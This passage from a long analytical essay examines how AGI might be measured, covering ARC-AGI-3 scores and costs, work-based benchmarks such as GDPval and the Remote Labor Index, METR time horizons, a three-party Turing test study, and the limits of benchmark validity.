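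Burnell and colleagues also argue for testing the whole system because a bare model's results don't represent how it will perform in use, with its other components. They point out that the human brain also has interacting modules, so being made of parts is no reason to discount a machine's score.

TNW's headline still goes too far. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 13.3% on the public ones. Tripling either score gives at most 40%. Astra needed the memory features to reach 99.9%, but an older model with the same features scored far lower, so most of the remaining difference must come from the model itself.

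An AGI criterion concerns what a system can do, so the adapter score is the better evidence. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions. The choice can change the ranking. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness and behind it with the adapter. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled. In March it had intended to report only the standard score, on the grounds that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding", though that description hardly fits ordinary memory.

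### Fewer moves, higher bills

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among only the people who completed each level. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, the leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then use about as few actions as a person.

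Astra's advantage is established only for experience within the game, which is not enough to conclude that it is a more efficient learner in Chollet's sense. The count begins when the game begins. Before that, Astra had trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, and Chollet's formula would treat any useful part of that training as priors or experience, both of which lower the score. The human players also brought knowledge, from evolution and from years of handling objects. The designers built the games to make most of this prior knowledge irrelevant, and it could even hinder earlier models, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept mistaking the games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong. But nobody has measured how much of Astra's earlier training was useful in the games.

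Comparing costs gives a different result. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 semi-private games, or about $342 a game. The human players received $115 for a 90-minute session of roughly nine games, or about $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. Astra cost roughly 20 to 27 times as much per game as a person. The standard harness cost even more, at about $475 a game for the 62.7% run.

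ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to power a player's brain would cost 0.067 cents a game. Astra cost around half a million times as much, but its price covers computers and the developer's margin as well as power. Comparing Astra's price with the fees paid to players is more informative, and the result will change as models get cheaper.

### Full marks, but not AGI

OpenAI cited Astra's score when it announced that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize did not agree, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports. ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, which real life often lacks.

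This refusal fits the foundation's own definition of AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra meets the efficiency condition if one counts actions, as the foundation chose to do, but not if one counts dollars. The test doesn't establish the "any skill" condition, because short games on a coloured grid cover a tiny part of what people can learn. Learning such games quickly shows real talent, but it doesn't show that the learner could also learn nursing, for example.

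The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes. *PotARCin* (2026), a follow-up to the first ARC test, notes that "skill acquisition" in ARC means working out a rule within a single task, not continuing to learn over time. A system could get full marks on all three tests and still be unable to learn a colleague's habits over a month. The refusal is therefore consistent with the definition.

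It fits less well with some of the foundation's claims about its tests. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the aim of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. If a test measured that whole gap, a score of 100% would mean that the gap had closed. It is more sensible to read each test as measuring only the part of the gap its designers had noticed. A low score is then good evidence that a system is not an AGI, but a high score removes only one reason to doubt that it is.

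Chollet's 2019 argument makes the foundation's refusal to count success on ARC-AGI-3 as AGI harder to defend. He could dismiss success at chess because playing chess is not the same as learning new things. ARC-AGI-3 does require learning new things, so the only remaining objection is that its range is too narrow. This is a good objection, but it depends on how broad a range would be enough, which the foundation hasn't said.

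### A criterion that keeps its distance

ARC-AGI-1 remained unbeaten for about five years. ARC-AGI-2 remained so for about sixteen months, until GPT-5.6 passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 for a little over five months, until Astra's result. Each time, the foundation has moved on to a new test, and in its paper it calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". If the criterion for AGI were just passing the latest test, no system could meet it for long.

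Another of the foundation's formulations avoids this problem. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) suggested that AGI will have arrived when no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI. On this view, replacing the test is legitimate because each new test is an attempt to show that such tasks still exist, and the criterion is met when these attempts fail. The shrinking intervals between tests would then themselves be evidence of progress.

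That criterion can be met only provisionally, as with Morris and colleagues' living benchmark. It also depends heavily on the imagination of the people looking for new tasks. To make it a usable standard, the foundation would have to say in advance how long the search should last, how many people must find a task easy, and how badly a machine must do at it. It has done part of this for individual games by requiring that two people in ten finish, but it has not said when the search should end.

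According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027 and wants it to test invention, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. The foundation argues that current AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, and cites as an example the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

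A test of invention may be hard to reconcile with the idea behind the series. The first three tests were persuasive because ordinary people could do the tasks after a few minutes' thought, so a machine's failure showed that it lacked an ability most people have. Most people have never had an important new idea in any field. ARC-AGI-4 will continue the series if it consists of small inventions that people in a test centre can manage. But if it requires originality found in one person in a thousand, a machine that fails will have fallen short of "any skill a human can" by a standard that nearly all people would also fail to meet.

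## Can real work serve as the criterion instead of tests?

Success at short games doesn't show whether a system could learn nursing, and the obvious way to find out is to give it a nurse's work. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who wrote a chapter on AI testing for the OECD, gives another reason to look beyond exams. They were designed to compare people or judge a person's fitness for a role, so the results can mislead when a machine takes them. An accountant needs to remember last week's meeting, for example, but accountancy exams don't test this because every human candidate can do it.

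### From the employment test to OpenAI's charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes a passage in which he explains that AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and that the fraction of these jobs they can do measures progress. Nilsson's lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. A program without a robot body could do perhaps half of those.

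The best-known definition of this type comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone who wanted to measure a system against this definition would first have to decide what nearly every word in it means.

| Words in the charter | What they leave open | What a tester would have to fix |
|---|---|---|
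| "highly autonomous" | How much a person may help | The number and kind of interventions allowed |
| "systems" | One system or a collection | Whether the same system must do every job |
| "outperform" | Better, faster, cheaper or all three | A measure, and how often the system must come out ahead |
| "humans" | Any adult, or people in that job | A comparison group for each kind of work |
| "most" | A share of jobs, tasks, hours or wages | The unit, and a figure such as 51% |
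| "economically valuable work" | Whether physical work counts, and at which year's prices | A dated list of work |

"Most" work can mean most jobs or most work measured by wages, and the two can differ widely. Imagine an economy of 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn $200,000 each. A system that outperforms all the clerks can do 60% of the jobs but only 18% of the work by wages. If competition from the system then cuts the price of clerical work by 90%, that share falls to about 2%, although the system is as capable as before. Automation tends to lower the price of the work it takes over, so a criterion based on current prices gets harder to meet as machines master more tasks. Using prices from before the system existed would solve this problem.

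OpenAI's wording has varied too. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated" where the charter has "highly autonomous", which would seem to include much ordinary machinery. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission without defining AGI. Todd reads the charter as requiring that one would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. That is stricter than the charter's "most", and it makes the employer's preferences part of the test.

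### Turning jobs into tests

Researchers collect pieces of finished work, give the system the same instructions and files the professional had, and compare the results. They use this method because they can't give a system several thousand jobs and wait a year.

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI used national statistics to choose occupations. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, among the mostly digital occupations in each, picked those with the highest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. The published results cover a subset of 220 tasks.

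For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, and kept 240 in fields such as architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. The original work took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and cost $632.60 on average. They keep 230 projects private for scoring.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of real work tasks, with 1,490 in 55 fields, about a tenth of them public. The researchers asked more than 250 experts for projects that had taken them days or weeks. One task is to move a shot of a running cheetah into a video of a different race, which means tracking the animal, cutting it out frame by frame and matching the colours.

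Scores on all three have risen quickly. The later figures below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the leaderboard *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* from Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best result at publication | Later result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 (October 2025) | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 (2026) | Experts judge the work at least as good as a professional's |
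| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, Manus (October 2025) | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness (June 2026) | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026, revised task set) | Full marks from a grading program |

In October 2025, one could read both that AI was close to matching professionals and that it could do almost none of their work. The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. GDPval's tasks are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, and each request includes everything the worker needs to know. The freelance projects are several times longer on average and depend much more on images, sound and three-dimensional design. Some of the early failures were crude, including corrupt files, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch,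 and an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

Manus, the best agent, also tended to succeed on cheaper projects. It completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Counting dollars instead of projects therefore roughly halves its score, even if prices don't change.

### Who says the work is good enough?

For GDPval, experts in the relevant occupation see the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison takes over an hour. The blinding is imperfect because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time. That rate is normal for judgements that include style and layout, but it means that a small lead is weak evidence of better work.

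The headline figure adds ties to wins, so two equally good professionals would each score above 50% if graders called any ties. If graders called a tie in 30% of cases, each professional would win 35% and tie 30%, for a score of 65%. GPT-5.5's 84.9% would mean it only equaled the professionals if graders had called a tie about 70% of the time, so it probably produces better work than they do on these tasks.

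The Remote Labor Index produces a verdict on the AI's work as well as a ranking. Three evaluators compare the work with a freelancer's, judging as a reasonable client would, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists for each project, but work could meet every item and still look amateurish. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because almost everything they saw was a clear failure. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves, and at 41.3% there should be many more close calls.

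A freelancer's own work is also a demanding standard, because freelancers chose which past projects to offer and presumably offered good ones. If a second freelancer did the same project, some clients would surely prefer the first version, so even a competent professional might score well below 100%. Measuring how far Claude Fable 5.2 is from the typical freelancer would require having other freelancers do the projects too.

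Sun and colleagues removed human judges almost entirely. A program compares the system's files with the expert's. Often it first checks a condition that any usable result must meet, such as a cutting tool's path not colliding with the workpiece, and gives zero if the result fails. It then measures the quality of results that pass. This is fast and consistent, but it limits which tasks the benchmark can include. "Design an RPG game with monsters" is ineligible because no program could mark it, whereas reproducing an existing game is allowed. The benchmark therefore can't test how well a system decides what to make when there is no reference copy, which is a good deal of professional skill.

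Partial credit also makes a large difference to scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's announcement, lists an average mark of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which includes credit for incomplete work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the leaderboard for the same version of the test, shows that Astra fully completed 34.2% of the tasks. On the revised task set, it completes 42.6%. The average mark is useful for tracking progress, but a client who orders a circuit board needs a finished one.

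### How often must it succeed?

Reliability matters in real work, where someone who gets only half their jobs right usually won't stay employed for long. It is central to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete in half of its attempts. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in minutes, because the eight hours refer to the human expert's time.

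The tasks come from three collections, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes: research engineering for machine learning, a broader set of software tasks, and short tasks that involve operating a computer. Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the curve reaches 0.8, which is h divided by 4^(1/k). The flatter the curve, the further the 80% horizon falls below the 50% horizon. It is half the 50% horizon if k is 2, a quarter if k is 1, and a sixteenth if k is 0.5.

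For recent models the curve is very flat. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, almost fourteen times shorter. For GPT-4 in 2023, the 50% horizon was about 4 minutes and the 80% horizon about 37 seconds. Extending the Opus 4.6 curve gives a horizon of about 14 minutes at 90% and about 9 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure should not be taken literally, because a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. But it suggests that an employer who needs the work to be right may learn little from the claim that a model "can do a day's work".

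Mistakes piling up over a long task can't fully explain the gap. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, that would be 4 hours 40 minutes. The real gap is much wider, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. The model must fail at some quick tasks and succeed at some very long ones. In *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant found the gap odd because the two horizons had historically moved together, and asked what might have caused it.

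The numbers call for caution for other reasons too. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it pays know less about the project than someone who works on it every day. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon doubles about every 196 days, but also reported that the newest models could do all but a few of the test's tasks. Opus 4.6's long horizon therefore depends on a handful of tasks, and Anthropic has since released a full new generation of models.

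How much reliability a criterion should demand depends on how much time and money it takes to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered having an expert ask a model for the work, review it, try again if it is bad, and do the task alone if the model never produces anything usable. They estimated that this could save time and money even with the models of 2025. A system that is right half the time can be worth using this way, but it is not "highly autonomous", because an expert who could have done the job still has to review the results.

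### Making the coffee

All of these tests leave out physical jobs such as housekeeper and roofer's helper. An older group of proposals includes physical work. *What is AGI?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) traces the best known of them to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot that could enter a strange house and make a cup of coffee. Researchers turned the prediction into a test. The test is difficult because the house is unfamiliar. A robot arm in a laboratory can repeat the movements for one coffee machine, but in somebody else's kitchen the robot has to find the machine, work out how it opens, and search for the filters.

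MIRI ranks the coffee test as less demanding than Ben Goertzel's 2012 "robot college student test", in which a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. It ranks the employment test as the most demanding of the three. Foresight Institute considers coffee-making a special case of the employment test, which seems right, since people do it for a living. Unlike the work samples, the student test requires years of cumulative learning.

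Robots already do some physical work commercially. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers, and the AGI Society includes the company's comparisons of crash rates with human drivers among its older benchmarks for abilities outside text. But driving is only one job, and a driverless taxi can't do other physical tasks such as making coffee. In early 2026, Todd gave making a sandwich as an example of something that general-purpose AI models did worse than almost anyone. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, against 27.6% for the previous version and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement is large, but the test takes place in simulation and Anthropic ran it in-house. A simulation can show whether a model can decide what a robot should do, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot could handle wet mugs and stiff lids with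 a real gripper.

### Is work the right thing to measure?

A work criterion is attractive because it needs no theory of the mind. Cognitive test batteries work only if someone has listed the right abilities, whereas a tester judging a work sample only has to check the result, for example whether the client gets usable building plans. The results also mean something to people outside the field, who may not care about coloured-grid puzzles but understand whether a website works.

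Actual employment would be a poor measure of ability, though. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* describes how cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who counted fewer notes and spent more time on customers. Counting the tellers who lost their jobs would not have shown that the machines could count money. Employment can also understate ability when the law requires a licensed person to do part of the work, such as signing a document. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they built GDPval partly to measure ability without waiting for adoption.

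Work samples avoid that problem but leave out much of what a job involves. GDPval has no tasks that require talking to colleagues or finding out what the client wants, and it reports that models do worse when the request leaves out context. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and any other work that requires interacting with a client or a team. These exclusions make the tests fair and repeatable, but they also remove the parts of the job that last for months, where weak long-term memory would hurt performance most.

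The charter's phrase "economically valuable work" leaves out some abilities because nobody pays for them. Cooking dinner counts in a restaurant but not at home, even if the cooking is identical, and bringing up a child counts only if the person doing it is paid, as a nanny is. A definition of general intelligence should not depend on whether the work is paid, so the phrase is best understood as a standard for economic impact rather than generality. Such a standard is reasonable to want, and its focus on economic impact explains why the phrase appeals to a company.

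The plural in the definitions causes the most trouble. Nilsson wrote of "AI programs" and the charter of "systems", so ten thousand programs could together meet either standard even if each were as narrow as a calculator. This has caused confusion in practice. When people were debating whether GPT-6 Astra was an AGI, the AGI Society had to point out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which appeared within days of the launch, came from a different and stronger internal model. Astra formalised and verified the proof.

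Mazeika and colleagues offer a way to distinguish one general system from a collection of narrow ones. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the new jobs those people retrained for. A system with general abilities could have learned those jobs too. They argue that an AI that automated all current remote work, without having been fitted to the particular tasks, would probably be able to take up new jobs as they appear. This suggests amending the employment test to require that one system do all the jobs, including some that did not exist when its developers trained it. Running that test would require measuring how quickly the system learns a new occupation, which brings back Chollet's question about learning.

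## When does a high score fail to show general ability?

A score on a game, a cognitive task or a piece of paid work is evidence of an ability only if that ability produced the score. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The Turing test is a good example of a failure of validity, because language models have now passed it and the transcripts show how they did so.

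### How language models passed the Turing test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. A machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing, which means they choose it as the person in about half its games.

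Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. The short version told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The longer version added a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, an older model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

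| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

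A machine passes in this sense when the experimenters fail to find a difference, which is more likely in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its 76 games with Prolific workers, which is not significantly below half. The same 42% over 760 games would be a clear failure. Jones and Bergen had two safeguards against passing a machine this way. ELIZA's low scores showed that the interrogators could spot a weak machine, and GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above half in both groups.

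### What the winners were good at

Two comparisons in the table suggest that the score depends little on problem-solving ability. GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA, although it can write working programs and ELIZA can't add. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score but didn't change its knowledge of mathematics.

The interrogators' behaviour explains this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were about style, such as a typing error. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a real person, so a model that showed everything it knew would have hurt its chances of passing as human.

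Benjamin Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". In the paper's more exact account, the score depends on how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, so a machine can outscore real people by fitting that idea better.

Jones and Bergen deny that the models passed through simple tricks alone, since each had to seem more human than half of the real people it met. This shows that the models were convincing, but the slang may still explain much of their success. Matching one's manner to an audience is a social skill and a small part of general ability, and people supplied some of that skill by writing the persona.

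### Questions the system has seen before

If a test's questions and answers are in a model's training text, the model may recall the answers without working them out. Researchers call this contamination. It matters even if we judge a model only by its performance, because recalling those answers doesn't help it answer new questions.

Many benchmarks are open to contamination because they reuse questions that may already be in a model's training data. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About four in ten reused questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

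The SAT, an American college entrance exam, may be an example. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated how unusual the questions in 20 benchmarks were in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. GPT-4o answered 98.3% of the SAT questions correctly, and they attribute such near-perfect scores to contamination because the questions are of a familiar type. This is plausible but not proven, since familiar questions may also be easy, and a rating of how common a question looks can't establish that a particular model trained on it.

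The best remedy is a held-out test, which Burnell and colleagues want for every faculty on their list. But held-out questions lose their value with use. To test a commercial model, the tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can learn from every published score whether its latest changes helped. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever holds them.

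### Preparing for the test

Developers who know what type of question to expect can raise a score without seeing the questions. Training on millions of similar puzzles may have raised scores on the second ARC test in this way. The persona prompt is a milder case, which Jones and Bergen described openly. They first tried five prompts and seven models, then kept the combinations that worked best.

Picking the best of several attempts inflates a score if the same games are used to pick the winner and to report its result. Suppose that five prompts each have a 50% chance of fooling an interrogator, and each plays 40 games. The highest scorer will win about 59% of its games on average. Jones and Bergen avoided this error by testing the chosen prompt on new participants. A developer that tries dozens of prompts and harnesses on one set of questions and then announces the best run makes this error,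 and readers cannot tell how many runs there were.

This is a good reason for independent auditors, who can fix the instructions in advance, decide how many attempts to allow, and publish all the results. A developer's own figures can mislead, as an example from medicine shows. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

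Auditing works less well when a developer has prepared a model for a broad range of tasks. If the model has been trained on every known type of puzzle, an honest auditor will still record a high score, and only a new type of task will show how far the model's skill extends.

### Tests that measure something else

A test can be private and honestly run and still measure the wrong ability. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, so a model could reason correctly and still lose marks for formatting.

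These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024, so it doesn't cover GDPval or the other large collections of real work.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of individual questions, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. In one classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) suggest that this puzzle may demand level 4 in modelling other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

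GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from the 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, which eases the concern about using a model as the judge.

A good test of logical reasoning should include both easy and hard reasoning problems and require little of any other ability. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions for the abilities its designers had named. Some were sensitive to quite different abilities.

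| Benchmark | What its designers meant to measure | A demand that varied widely instead |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Finding the relevant details in a text |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of the applied and social sciences |

A high score on MedCalcBench may therefore mostly reflect careful reading of patients' notes, so entering it under mathematics in a cognitive profile would be a mistake. Designers can use the ratings to discard questions with unwanted demands before giving the test.

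### Different conditions for people and machines

Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline, and a baseline can mislead if people and machines took the test under different conditions. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test experiment, the winning models were given a carefully chosen character to play, while the people had to be themselves. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

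The models also received recent news and, for the games with students, details of current psychology courses. The human witnesses got no such briefing, but withholding it from the models would have made the comparison less fair, because students already know what is happening on their own campus. Burnell and colleagues' requirement of equal conditions would have ruled out the persona. It is less useful for judging the news briefing, because people and machines given the same instructions still don't have the same information.

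Testers can often settle such doubts by varying the conditions for both sides. If half of the human witnesses had also played the persona, the experiment would have shown how much of GPT-4.5's lead came from the model and how much from the persona. The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 allow a similar comparison for machines.

### Small changes, large drops

A score that reflects general ability should stay about the same when conditions unrelated to that ability change. LLaMa without the persona won 47% of its games when the judges were Prolific workers, but only 26% when they were undergraduates.

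Zhou and colleagues compare math results for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, an olympiad-style benchmark, and 13.3% on the harder half. All three are described as tests of mathematical reasoning, so someone who saw only one score could conclude either that the model reasons well or that it can't reason, depending on which score it was.

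A drop like this does not prove that the model's skill is shallow, because olympiad problems demand more, and most people who can do school word problems also fail at them. A drop is stronger evidence of shallow skill when it follows a change that would not trouble anyone who had the ability, such as new wording or different numbers. Bean and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to minor rewording, and that human exams rarely check for this because they don't ask the same question in several ways. They also give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will cope with large numbers.

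The format of a test can change a score even when the ability stays the same. A model that guesses at random gets about 25% on questions with four options. A model that gets 95% of sums right will score only about 60% if the tester groups the sums in tens and gives no credit for a group with a mistake in it. Burnell and colleagues recommend mixing multiple-choice questions with open ones, text with images, and single steps with longer tasks. If a score stays high across formats, it is much harder to attribute to any one of them.

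### Predicting success on unseen tasks

When we call a system generally able, we predict how well it will do on tasks it has not yet been given. An average score is a poor basis for that prediction. The demand scales are meant to provide a better one, and researchers can measure how well the scales succeed.

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the rated questions and plotted how each model's success rate fell as the demand rose. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. LLaMa-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and an average score of 62% on the relevant questions. According to the 2025 version, adding many copies of the hardest questions would push the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Unlike the average, the ability level is meant to describe the model independently of which questions were chosen.

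The team then trained a simple statistical program to predict, from a question's demand ratings and how easy it was to guess, whether a given model would answer correctly. They judged the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gave better odds to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does a forecast based only on the model's average accuracy, because it gives every question the same odds. Perfect prediction scores 1.

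The program scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not trained on, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks it had not trained on. A rival method, which retrained a language model on the full text of the questions, matched it on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further on new benchmarks. The rival also needed 300 hours of computing for each model, while the simple program took four seconds.

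This is a good result, and more than most benchmarks can offer. But prediction got worse as the questions became less familiar, and those are the questions where it matters most for judging general ability. The loss on new benchmarks was also larger for reasoning models (0.05 to 0.11), which now lead the field, than for the others (0.01 to 0.06). The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Zhou and colleagues say that their collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above, so finding the limits of current systems would require harder ones.

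All the questions also came from existing benchmarks. The scales can correct for what those benchmarks measure by accident, but the study provides no evidence about the kinds of tasks that benchmark designers leave out.

### Tasks that are hard to mark

An observable criterion counts only results that outsiders can check, and testers prefer results that are easy to check. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a stored one. Only 13% used any human ratings, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

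AI systems are generally better at tasks that are easy to mark, so high scores on those tasks can overstate their general ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, attributes progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and a program rewards the successful ones. It works best where a program can recognise success, so the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on.

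Suppose that half of all intellectual work is easy to mark, and that a system succeeds at 90% of that half and 30% of the rest. Its success rate across all intellectual work is 60%. But even if no one cheats, it will score 84% on a benchmark where nine in ten tasks are easy to mark.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had leading AI agents do open-ended research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Reviewers also reject plenty of human work, so the strength of this evidence depends on how the same reviewers would treat papers by competent junior researchers.

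METR has found a similar gap. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI for the November 2026 update of its time-horizon research, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-verify tasks and is improving quickly at nearly all of them, though perhaps more slowly at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing. Todd's examples include a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in fields such as philosophy and decision theory, which suggests that testers can measure more than one might expect.

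Todd and METR can both be right, because a system can be behind and catching up. The rate of improvement matters more for a forecast, but whether a system meets a criterion today depends on the level it has reached. A test that leaves out open-ended work will overstate that level.

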